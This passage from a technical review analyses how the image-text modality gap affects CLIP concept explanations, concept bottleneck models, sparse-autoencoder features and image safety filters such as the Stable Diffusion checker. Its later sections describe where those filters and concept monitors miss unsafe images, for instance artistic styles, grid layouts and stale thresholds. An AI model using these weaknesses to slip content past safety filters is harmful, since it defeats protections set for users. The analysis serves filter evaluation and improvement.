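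Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger amounts and measured how far the predicted class stayed ahead of the others. FaithTrace again did best, but the steps followed the same directions, so this is not an independent check either. A ResNet or similar classifier mistook a jay in one photograph for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as the explanation. Most training images of the heron show wetlands, so the explanation is plausible. Replacing the background and rerunning the classifier would test it directly.

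The gap may affect the sign of the influence. Descriptions picked at random from the candidates had negative influence for 62% to 86% of photographs, although language models had written them to fit the predicted class. All texts lie on the same side of the gap, so every direction $v_t$ includes a shared step from the image region towards the text region. If that step lowers the class score, an accurate description can have negative influence. Repeating the calculation with mean-centred embeddings would show how much of the negative influence comes from the gap.

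### Comparing concepts within one image

A concept score is the similarity between an image embedding and the text embedding of a named concept. In the constant-offset model with CLIP's gap of 0.82, a truck photograph whose similarity in meaning is 0.6 to "wheels" and 0.4 to "ears" gets concept scores of 0.33 and 0.16. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.5, but the photograph still matches "wheels" better than "ears" because the offset lowers both scores without changing their order.

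*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing specifications that compare how strongly an image matches different concepts. A specification might require that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", the image matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears". An image counts as containing a concept if it matches that concept more strongly than a list of irrelevant ones, so the language needs no threshold.

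The comparison also simplifies the mathematics. If z is the image embedding and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the concept embeddings, the length of z appears on both sides and cancels:

$$\cos(z,q_1)>\cos(z,q_2)\iff z\cdot\left(\frac{q_1}{\|q_1\|}-\frac{q_2}{\|q_2\|}\right)>0$$

A gap perpendicular to the difference between the two concept vectors does not affect this inequality. The method can break that condition slightly because it averages several captions to form each concept embedding. Averaging varied captions shortens the vector, and rescaling it to length one then enlarges its component along the gap. If the averages for two concepts have lengths of 0.90 and 0.95, the gap lowers their scores by 0.187 and 0.177, a difference of 0.01 that could reverse a close comparison.

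Mangal and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet18 trained on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. They fitted a linear map from the ResNet's features to CLIP's embeddings, as in Text-To-Concept. Both the predicted class and the concept scores then depend on linear operations, so a solver can search for counterexamples without analysing the whole network. A counterexample is a feature vector that the classifier would label "truck" but that matches "ears" at least as strongly as "wheels". If the chosen region contains none, the specification holds throughout it.

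The region is hard to choose. One version let each feature take any value between its lowest and highest among images that the classifier labels as trucks. Many of the resulting combinations correspond to no real image, and the solver found violations. Smaller regions, built from images that activate similar sets of neurons, had fewer and milder violations. A few had none, but only because they had shrunk to a single feature vector. The proofs therefore cover small neighbourhoods, and they show which of two CLIP scores is higher, which may not match the content of the photograph.

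### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", and a final layer predicts the class from those scores. A reviewer can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

A constant offset does little harm if all the scores come from images, because it adds the same amount to the final layer's input for every image and the intercept absorbs it. The offset matters when a reviewer overwrites a score by hand. In the truck example, 0.33 already means a good match, so replacing it with 1 to mark "wheels" as present would give the final layer a value far outside its usual range.

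A more serious problem is that a model can predict accurately without meaningful concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in the embedding space. On CIFAR-100, models with real concept names were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. If the embeddings vary in only m dimensions, their projections onto m random directions are generally enough to reconstruct them, and a final layer can then make the original prediction without using the names.

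They therefore tested the concepts directly on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. Each model learned its concepts from a different source of labels. They measured how often each model's concepts were correct, and how accurately the model classified images with its own trained final layer. They then replaced that layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Random guessing would classify about 3% of images correctly.

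| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct (%) | Class accuracy, trained final layer (%) | Class accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

DINOv3 is an image encoder used here with matching text embeddings, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a written phrase. With CLIP's labels, only 56% of the concepts were correct, but the model still classified 99% of images correctly, so accuracy on the final task showed almost none of this failure.

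Grounding DINO's 85% accuracy is also misleading. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that detects few of them can be right most of the time and still be useless for identifying the object. Grounding DINO rarely detected concepts that were present, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural photographs rather than drawn shapes.

The row with 25% random errors shows that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Random errors cancel out during training, but systematic ones do not, such as when a labelling model labels a boat as present wherever it detects water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the classifier's features. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But it also had by far the worst result under the correct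 rule, so the correlation alone is a poor way to choose a source of labels.

Their other warning sign worked better. When concept labels come from a different set of images than the task uses, a reviewer can train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it can do this, the less the concepts can be trusted. This measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the concepts' actual error, and it requires no concept labels for the task.

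Even accurate concept scores can carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it for each concept as

$$\mathrm{CTL}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I(\hat c;y)$ is the information the model's score gives about the class y, $I(c;y)$ is the information the true value gives, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. A positive result means that the score reveals more about the class than the concept's true value does. In a model that sorted news articles with photographs, the score for "athletic performance" was high for sports, as expected. Early in training, it also separated food, music and technology articles from one another, although the concept gives no reason to distinguish them.

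On this news task, a standard bottleneck model had a leakage of 0.388. Adding a penalty for leakage and a more flexible final layer reduced it to 0.005, while accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained final layer instead. One layer converts image embeddings into concept scores, another does the same for text, and the model matches an image to a class description through the concepts they share. An object detector supplies the training labels for images and a language model supplies those for text, so the labels do not depend on comparing CLIP's image embeddings with its text embeddings. Accuracy averaged 3.9 points below CLIP's on datasets the model had trained on and 9.8 points below on new ones.

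### Rebuilding an image from concepts

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid training altogether. For each image, they retrieve the 2,048 nearest phrases from a bank of about five million and look for a weighted sum of the phrases' embeddings that reproduces the image embedding x:

$$\min_w\;\Big\|x-\sum_k w_k\,t_k\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_k|$$

The second term pushes most of the weights $w_k$ to zero, so only a short list of concepts remains. The rebuilt embedding then replaces the original in zero-shot classification.

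Rebuilding the image embeddings roughly halved their distance to the class descriptions, from $1.74\times10^{-3}$ to $0.86\times10^{-3}$. These figures are on a different scale from CLIP's usual gap of 0.82, and only their ratio is informative. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 53.7% to 54.3%, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap is the reason.

That explanation is doubtful, because removing a constant offset does not change which class description is nearest. With a smaller bank of phrases from Flickr30k, accuracy fell to 52.6%, even though the rebuilt embeddings were still sums of text embeddings. Rebuilding also lowered ImageNet accuracy for two of the largest models tested, from 79.0% to 78.3% and from 83.9% to 83.4%. The choice of concepts probably matters more than the distance.

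The gap can also distort the explanation. In the constant-offset model, every phrase lies on the opposite side of the gap from the image, so each positive weight moves the sum further from the image in that direction. For a single phrase with no penalty, the best weight is the phrase's cosine with the image, which is 0.33 when their similarity in meaning is 0.6. At a similarity of 0.1 the weight is -0.09, so a weakly related concept appears negated. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the concept with the largest weight was "NOT maltese dog terrier". That may reflect a real contrast between the breeds, but negative weights are hard to interpret until the gap has been removed, for example by mean-centring.

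### Telling the causes of a wrong explanation apart

A misleading explanation can come from the gap, from a concept that the encoder represents poorly, or from leakage. The simplest check for the gap is to repeat the analysis with mean-centred embeddings and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues did this with a linear classifier trained on written ImageNet descriptions. It labelled 99.7% of new descriptions correctly but only 49.5% of photographs. Centring raised the accuracy on photographs to only 50.5%, which suggests that the gap was not the main cause. They attribute the low accuracy to the descriptions, which were too uniform to teach the classifier the boundaries between classes.

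Finding poorly represented concepts requires images with known content. Mangal and colleagues counted how often each expected comparison held on test photographs, and excluded unreliable comparisons before attempting any proofs. For trucks, CLIP usually ranked relevant concepts above irrelevant ones, except in comparisons that involved the concept "text". A constant offset between image and text embeddings cannot explain such failures.

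A linear probe can narrow down the cause further. If a probe trained on labelled images also fails to detect the concept, the image embedding probably lacks the information, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. If the probe succeeds, the image embedding contains the information, but the concept's text embedding points in the wrong direction. Koishigarina and colleagues found this to be the case for the colours of objects.

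The most direct test for leakage is to replace a model's concept scores with the true values. If the model relies on what the concepts mean, its predictions should improve or stay the same. When Moreau and colleagues did this on the news task, the model with the leakage penalty became steadily more accurate as they corrected more concepts. A competing model, CT-CBM, became less accurate, which suggests that the corrections erased hidden information it depended on. Replacing the final layer with a correct rule, as in the Elements experiment, is a less specific test, because accuracy falls whether the concepts are leaky or wrong.

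The correction test depends on the accuracy of the values it treats as true. For the news articles, each value was the sum of a similarity score from a larger CLIP model and one from a text-embedding model. If those models misjudge a concept, the "corrected" score contains the same mistake, and a bottleneck model that has learned to copy it will pass the test. Detecting such shared errors requires labels from people who have looked at the images.

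## Breaking embeddings into concepts

The concept scores in the previous section need a list of names, so they can miss anything not on the list. A sparse autoencoder finds its own concepts, and a reviewer names them afterwards. However, many of the concepts it finds in CLIP's embeddings respond only to images or only to text.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, the dictionary. For an embedding x, a common version computes

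$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j\,w_j$$

The matrix W and the learned constants b and c give each direction $w_j$ a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps only the K highest. The remaining scores are the activations $z_j$, which set how much of each direction goes into the sum. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$.

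In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) used 8,192 directions for CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings and kept at most 32 for each input. The photograph of the dog on the beach might become b plus 0.5 times a "dog" direction, 0.4 times a "beach" direction and some smaller terms. When only 32 directions can be active, those that recur across many inputs lower the error most. Researchers therefore hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

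### Two entries for one concept

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of MS COCO images and captions. They used four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature they computed a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

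$$\text{modality score}_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}(z_j)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}(z_j)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}(z_j)}$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. Weighting features by their average activation made this pattern much stronger, because almost all of the activation came from single-modality features.

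The resulting dictionary has one entry for "dog" in photographs and another for "dog" in captions. A monitor that checks only the caption entry will miss a photograph of a dog, even if CLIP matches the photograph to the word "dog".

CLIP's own output entries show a weaker version of this separation. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted the output entries of a large OpenCLIP model by how much of their magnitude came from images. Deleting the 426 image-dominant entries lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, but deleting 426 random entries lowered it almost as much, to 75.7%. Deleting the 554 text-dominant entries lowered a text classifier's accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 points for random entries. Most of the information these classifiers used was therefore not confined to the entries dominated by one modality.

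### Different directions for the same concept

A shared entry would work well if "dog" had the same direction in image and text embeddings. Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (June 2026) by training one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings. They then looked for image and text features that were active on the same matched pairs. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, the features' directions usually differed, even when their activations had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

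Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 65 human-labelled object categories in MS COCO. For each category, they picked the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished it. The average cosine between the two was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the image and text features for a category like "dog" are related but far from interchangeable. Directions also vary between training runs, but they found larger distances between image and text features than between features from two autoencoders trained on the same modality.

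This difference gives the autoencoder's loss a reason to prefer two entries. Let ρ be the cosine between the image direction and the text direction of one concept. If a single entry has to serve both, the best choice lies halfway between them and loses a share of the concept's squared strength equal to

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

At ρ = 0.49, the loss is about 26%, whereas with two separate entries it is zero. Lee and colleagues proved that when concepts are rare and the dictionary has at least two entries per concept, giving each direction its own entry minimises the loss to a first approximation.

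A smaller dictionary forces some directions to share an entry, but the loss groups them by angle and strength rather than by meaning. The image direction for "dog" might share an entry with the image direction for "wolf" instead of the caption direction for "dog".

### How much of the split comes from the offset

An autoencoder can represent a constant offset with just two features, one active for every image and the other for every text. The offset alone therefore does not require a separate pair of features for every concept.

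The offset can still make other features respond to only images or only texts, because a feature is active only when its score passes a cutoff. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many such features, even though their directions barely separated images from texts. As with a linear classifier, a direction that points even slightly along the gap gives photographs higher scores than captions with the same meaning. With a cutoff of 0.30, a "dog" feature would be active for a photograph that scores 0.34 but zero for its caption, which scores 0.26.

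Lee and colleagues also prove that if matched pairs have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. But a single concept present in every input would satisfy the theorem while adding only a constant offset. The angles they measured are better evidence of a difference beyond such an offset, because each autoencoder had its own constants, which could absorb the mean of its modality.

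Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing features. They trained autoencoders on a million LAION embeddings from each of six encoders, with a small penalty that encourages similar activations for matched images and captions. Most features were active in both modalities. A few single-modality features had very high activations and behaved like an offset, while others captured details such as badly cropped images or patterns in names.

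Deleting all the single-modality features nearly closed the gap, including the mismatch in neighbour distances that remains after a mean shift. This is partly because the deleted features were exactly those that distinguish images from texts. The effect on retrieval is more informative. Deletion reduced recall by 0.021 or less for five of the encoders, but by 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model. The paper's conclusion that deletion does not harm performance is too strong for that model.

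In audio-text models, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, separated the offset from the rest explicitly. They subtracted the mean of each modality from matched text and audio embeddings, stacked the results in matrices T and A, and applied a singular value decomposition:

$$T^{\top}A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of U is a text direction, and the matching column of V is the audio direction that varies with it most strongly. The diagonal entries of Σ measure how strongly each pair varies together, and they fell close to zero within the first 100 of several hundred directions. The cosine between matching directions rose briefly and then dropped sharply.

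Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the space into a mean offset, a small "head" of shared meaning and a long "tail" specific to each modality. Keeping only the head allowed a captioning system trained on text embeddings to describe audio almost as well as a fully supervised one. Once the shared variation is close to zero, the decomposition pairs directions almost arbitrarily, so the low cosines in the tail do not show that shared concepts have different directions there.

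Dhimoïla and colleagues found many features that serve both modalities, while Lee and colleagues found large angles between corresponding features. These results may be compatible. In Lee and colleagues' analysis of a single concept, a penalty of this type merges two directions with a cosine of 0.49 only if its weight exceeds about 0.69. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001. The papers scale the penalty differently, but such a small weight probably merged only directions that were already very close.

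Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns the image and text directions of frequent concepts more closely because these concepts contribute more to the similarity of matched pairs. If so, the two directions would be furthest apart for rare concepts, which are often the ones a safety monitor needs to detect.

### Group-sparse autoencoders

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli add a penalty that makes it cheaper for a matched image and caption to activate the same features. If their activations are z and v, the penalty is

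$$L_{\text{group}}=\sum_j\sqrt{z_j^2+v_j^2}$$

If the photograph and the caption each activate one feature with strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the features differ and 1.41 when they are the same. A second version, the masked autoencoder, also blocks the same random set of features for an image and its caption during training.

The table shows how many features were active at least once across 10,000 matched pairs. Accuracy is for zero-shot ImageNet classification using the activations instead of the embeddings.

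| Encoder and autoencoder | Active for both | Active for one modality | Never active | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, standard | 3,206 | 3,824 | 5,258 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP2, group-sparse | 6,584 | 3,426 | 2,278 | 47.7 |
| SigLIP2, masked | 6,972 | 3,441 | 1,875 | 48.1 |
| CLIP, standard | 5,364 | 2,770 | 58 | 18.9 |
| CLIP, group-sparse | 6,987 | 1,166 | 39 | 23.7 |
| CLIP, masked | 6,909 | 1,238 | 45 | 24.7 |

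With masking, the share of active features that served both modalities rose from 46% to 67% for SigLIP2 and from 66% to 85% for CLIP. In SigLIP2, however, the increase came mostly from previously inactive features, and the number of single-modality features hardly changed. The count is also lenient, because a feature that is active for thousands of images and only one caption counts as serving both. This helps explain why even the standard autoencoder looks less split by this count than by modality score.

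The new penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the group-sparse version also has a separate constant b for each modality, which can absorb the offset, while the standard version has only one. Accuracy remained far below the 68.6% that both encoders reach with their original embeddings. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CLIP, the penalty raised the reconstruction error on MS COCO from 0.090 to 0.105.

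### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the autoencoder selects features. A standard encoder scores all of them at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, which selects one at a time:

1. Subtract b from the embedding to get the part that still needs explaining, the residual.
2. Find the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, and use that dot product as its activation.
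3. Subtract the activation times the direction from the residual, then return to step 2.

The first feature selected for a text embedding may mainly represent the offset of text from images. Subtracting it would leave a residual that resembles a mean-centred embedding, so later steps could find what the text shares with images. Costa and colleagues suggest this explains why their features had a much flatter distribution of modality scores than those of standard autoencoders, with many in the middle of the range.

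Their method also reconstructed embeddings more accurately with the same number of active features, in CLIP, SigLIP and two image-only models. It therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy to get shared features, as the group-sparse penalty does. But a greedy choice at one step can rule out a better combination later, and the authors expect the method to work poorly for some arrangements of concepts.

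Matching pursuit alone does not remove the split. Dhimoïla and colleagues used it in all their autoencoders, but without their penalty, features that served both modalities explained only 0.33 times as much of the image-text alignment in the smaller CLIP model as single-modality features did. With the penalty, they explained 4.23 times as much. This ratio rose less for the other five encoders, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, although the paper describes the improvement as more than tenfold across models. The share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.7% for the smaller CLIP model and by about one percentage point or less for the others.

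### Linking separate entries after training

Lee and colleagues keep the two entries and link them. They train an autoencoder for each modality, measure the correlation between the activations of each image feature and each text feature on matched image-text pairs, and choose the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation. The pairing only renumbers the text features, so it cannot affect reconstruction.

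They compared the alternatives on CLIP with the same total number of parameters. Recall is for the top result on MS COCO, using activations.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Caption recall | Image recall | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
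| Separate autoencoders, not linked | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate autoencoders, linked | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Linking achieved more than twice the recall of any shared autoencoder, without worsening reconstruction. The row for Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty is not a full test of their method, because Lee and colleagues selected features with TopK rather than matching pursuit.

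Even the linked features lose much of what CLIP can do. In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, the original embeddings had a caption recall of 50% and an image recall of 30%. One-to-one links may be part of the problem, since a concept with one image feature can have several text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a feature for surfboards in photographs was connected to a group of caption features.

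### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) make CLIP's embeddings sparse during training, which removes the need for a separate autoencoder. They widen the final layer from 768 to 55,296 entries and apply ReLU, so no entry can be negative. Contrastive training then leaves fewer than 1% of the entries active for a given input.

This design directly discourages splitting a concept into separate image and text entries. The similarity of an image and a caption is now a sum of products of non-negative entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. If "dog" used one entry for images and another for text, both products would be zero and the concept would add nothing to the score. An ordinary autoencoder's loss does not compare an image with its caption.

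Most entries in the trained model responded to both images and text, as they already did after 1% of training. Qin and colleagues named entries by the words that activated them most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. The names usually matched the images that activated the same entries, although an entry labelled "British" responded mainly to city names and to images of currency, buildings and food.

The sparse model reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained as a baseline, but it averaged slightly higher across six such datasets, at 75.6% against 75.1%. On MS COCO, caption recall fell from 62.7% to 59.9% and image recall from 45.5% to 43.7%. The wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may account for some of the model's good results. Reconstruction error doesn't apply because there are no original embeddings to reconstruct.

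For an organisation that can train its own encoder, this is more promising than repairing a split dictionary. But it doesn't help explain a CLIP model that is already in use, because the sparse model is a different network and may have learned different concepts.

### Reading a monitor's features by their text labels

A common way to name a feature is to find the word or phrase whose text embedding is most similar to the feature's direction. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli tested the consequences of this method with a linear probe that detects blonde hair in celebrity photographs. They named each feature from a list of 15,000 words and phrases, then ranked the features by the dot product of their direction with the probe's weights.

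With the standard autoencoder, the leading names included "beautiful blonde" but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the masked autoencoder, they included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", which suggests that the probe may rely partly on gender. A reviewer using the standard autoencoder could have missed that possibility.

A constant offset cannot explain the strange names, because all the candidates are texts and the offset would shift them all equally. A more likely cause is that the same concept has different directions in images and texts, so an image feature for blonde hair may lie closer to an unrelated phrase than to its own description.

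A reviewer should therefore treat a text label on an image feature as a guess and check it against the images that activate the feature most. The reviewer can also check the feature's modality score. If a feature labelled "weapon" has a score near 0, it responds almost entirely to text, so a reading of zero on a photograph is no evidence that a weapon is absent.

To find the corresponding image feature, a reviewer can use matched pairs, as Lee and colleagues do, or the Bridge Score that Papadimitriou and colleagues propose:

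$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big(z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big)\;(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The expectation is over matched pairs, so the score is high when image feature i and text feature j are often active together and have similar directions. Multiplying by the dot product could give a low score to a correct match whose directions are far apart, so the plain correlation is safer for building a monitor. The monitor can raise an alert when any of the linked features is active.

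Features for rare concepts, such as yaks, may disappear or change when someone retrains the autoencoder. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, and the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. For a rare but dangerous concept, a linear probe trained on labelled images is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder finding the concept.

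## Safety filters that compare images with written concepts

Software can also use concept scores to block images automatically. The best-known example is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from written prompts. The checker compares every finished image with a fixed list of written concepts and blocks the image if any score exceeds its threshold. Each comparison crosses the modality gap, and a constant offset can make the thresholds unreliable.

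### How the Stable Diffusion checker decides

The checker comes from CompVis, the research group behind Stable Diffusion. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model but leaves many other fields blank. The public code, Hugging Face's *safety checker*, gives the full procedure:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 20 stored concept embeddings, of which 17 are unsafe concepts and three are "special care" concepts.
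3. It subtracts a separate threshold from each score.
4. If any special-care result is above zero, it adds 0.01 to the results for all 17 unsafe concepts.
5. If any of those 17 results is then above zero, it blocks the image.

With $x$ for the image embedding, $t_c$ for the embedding of unsafe concept c and $\theta_c$ for its threshold, the checker blocks an image when

$$\cos(x,t_c)-\theta_c+\delta>0\quad\text{for at least one }c$$

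where δ is 0.01 if a special-care concept has passed its own threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an unsafe concept has a threshold of 0.200 and an image scores 0.195. The image normally passes, but if it also matches a special-care concept, its result is 0.005 and the checker blocks it. A special-care match alone never blocks an image.

Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a commented version of the same design in another programming language, confirms that the stored embeddings come from CLIP's text model and that the thresholds are "hand-engineered". The developers deliberately left the concepts' names out of the code, according to a copy of the Stable Diffusion v1-5 model card in Hugging Face's *sd nsfw*. Boykis (2022), who went through the code line by line, concluded that content safety remains largely a matter of human judgement. According to a comment in the code, a stronger filter will also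 block more harmless images.

### What a tuned threshold absorbs

A constant offset does little harm to this design if the developers chose the thresholds by looking at the scores of real images. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of those images, and write each image as $x=\mu+\tilde x$. The checker's rule, without the special-care adjustment, becomes

$$\tilde x\cdot t_c>\theta_c-\mu\cdot t_c$$

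The term $\mu\cdot t_c$ is the average score of concept c, and it contains the whole effect of the offset. A developer who adjusts $\theta_c$ until the right images pass has already accounted for this term. Mean-centring the images would change the scores, but with readjusted thresholds the checker would make the same decisions, apart from small effects of rescaling the embeddings.

Separate thresholds for each concept are important because average scores differ. Suppose harmless images score 0.12 on average for one concept and 0.18 for another. A shared threshold of 0.20 would be 0.08 above the first average but only 0.02 above the second, so the second concept would cause many more false alarms.

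*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Q16, a filter that needs no threshold. It compares each image with two text embeddings, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones, and classifies the image by whichever is nearer. An offset that affects both scores equally therefore doesn't change the result. The developers started with embeddings of ordinary sentences and adjusted them on 2,941 labelled images, so this filter too depends on image data.

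### When the thresholds stop fitting

A threshold allows for the offset only under the conditions in which it was tuned, and replacing the encoder changes those conditions most directly. In the constant-offset model, a threshold of 0.20 with CLIP ViT-L/14, which has a gap of 0.81 on MS COCO, blocks images whose similarity in meaning to a concept exceeds 0.44. With SigLIP's gap of 1.04, the same threshold blocks only images whose similarity exceeds 0.64, so the filter would miss much more. After replacing the encoder, the developer must retune every threshold as well as recompute the concept embeddings.

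New kinds of image cause a subtler problem. If their average embedding is $\mu'$ instead of $\mu$, each threshold is wrong by

$$(\mu'-\mu)\cdot t_c$$

Suppose oil paintings score 0.03 higher than photographs for a concept such as "nude", regardless of what they show. The filter is then 0.03 too strict for paintings, an error three times as large as the special-care adjustment.

This can happen when developers attach an old checker to a new generator. Hugging Face's software for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, did not include the checker, and a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* gives code for adding it. The checker has its own copy of CLIP, so the encoder stays the same, but the images come from a different model. The thresholds are also older than SDXL, because the file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) lists an upload of the checker's weights in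 August 2022 and, after that, only copies in another file format.

A concept's text description is not enough to set its threshold. The text encoder supplies the concept's embedding $t_c$, but the average score $\mu\cdot t_c$ also depends on images. An operator can estimate the threshold without collecting unsafe images by scoring a large set of harmless ones and choosing the value that, say, 0.1% of them exceed. With 10,000 harmless images, only ten would exceed it, so the estimate would be rough. Seventeen concepts with this error rate could together block up to 1.7% of harmless images. Measuring how many unsafe images the filter misses still requires unsafe examples.

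A threshold taken from a filter that compares text with text would let through nearly all unsafe images, because images score lower than equally relevant texts.

### Detection on real and AI-generated images

Qu and colleagues tested the checker and other filters on about 10,000 images. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones, for 158 unsafe keywords and labelled the results by hand as safe or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) for sexual images, the only category in which they tested the checker.

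| Filter | How it decides | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Compares CLIP image embeddings with written concepts | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Classifier on CLIP image embeddings, trained on web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | Classifier on CLIP image embeddings, trained on 800 AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet | Separate image network, trained on about 160,000 web images | 0.650 | 0.596 |

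The checker is meant to check AI-generated images, but it did worse on them than on real ones. NSFW_Detector's score fell by almost exactly the same amount, and the modality gap cannot explain that fall because NSFW_Detector never compares images with text. Training data is a better explanation than thresholds that suit real images, since MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, did better on them.

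Qu and colleagues found that many of the AI-generated images the filters missed had an artistic style or combined several pictures in a grid. They then made 153 variations of 17 real images that the filters had classified correctly, using a stronger oil-painting style or more grid cells. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The experiment did not include the Stable Diffusion checker.

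The checker beat all three labelled-image classifiers on real images in this benchmark, so comparing images with written concepts was not a clear disadvantage. The harmless images were unusually hard because they came from searches for unsafe keywords, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) still rejected the checker for research on image editing because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users.

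In a second experiment, Qu and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by using the same CLIP encoder and training images for both. For one, they trained a small neural network on the image embeddings for each of 11 unsafe categories. For the other, they adjusted text embeddings, as Q16 does.

| Test set | Classifier on image embeddings | Adjusted text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 0.859 | 0.687 |
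| Morally positive and negative images | 0.365 | 0.623 |
| AI-generated images | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| Pornography | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 |

The image classifier did better on data like its training set, while the text embeddings did better on four of the five outside sets. The classifier's scores on those five sets average 0.70 (the paper gives 0.752), and the text embeddings' scores average 0.80. This advantage is less convincing than it looks because three of the five sets contain only unsafe images, so a filter that blocked everything would score 1.0 on them. On the other two, each method did better on one.

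### Comparing images with images

A filter can also store labelled example images and give each new image the label of its nearest neighbour. It then compares images only with other images, so a constant offset between image and text embeddings has no effect, and the filter needs no threshold.

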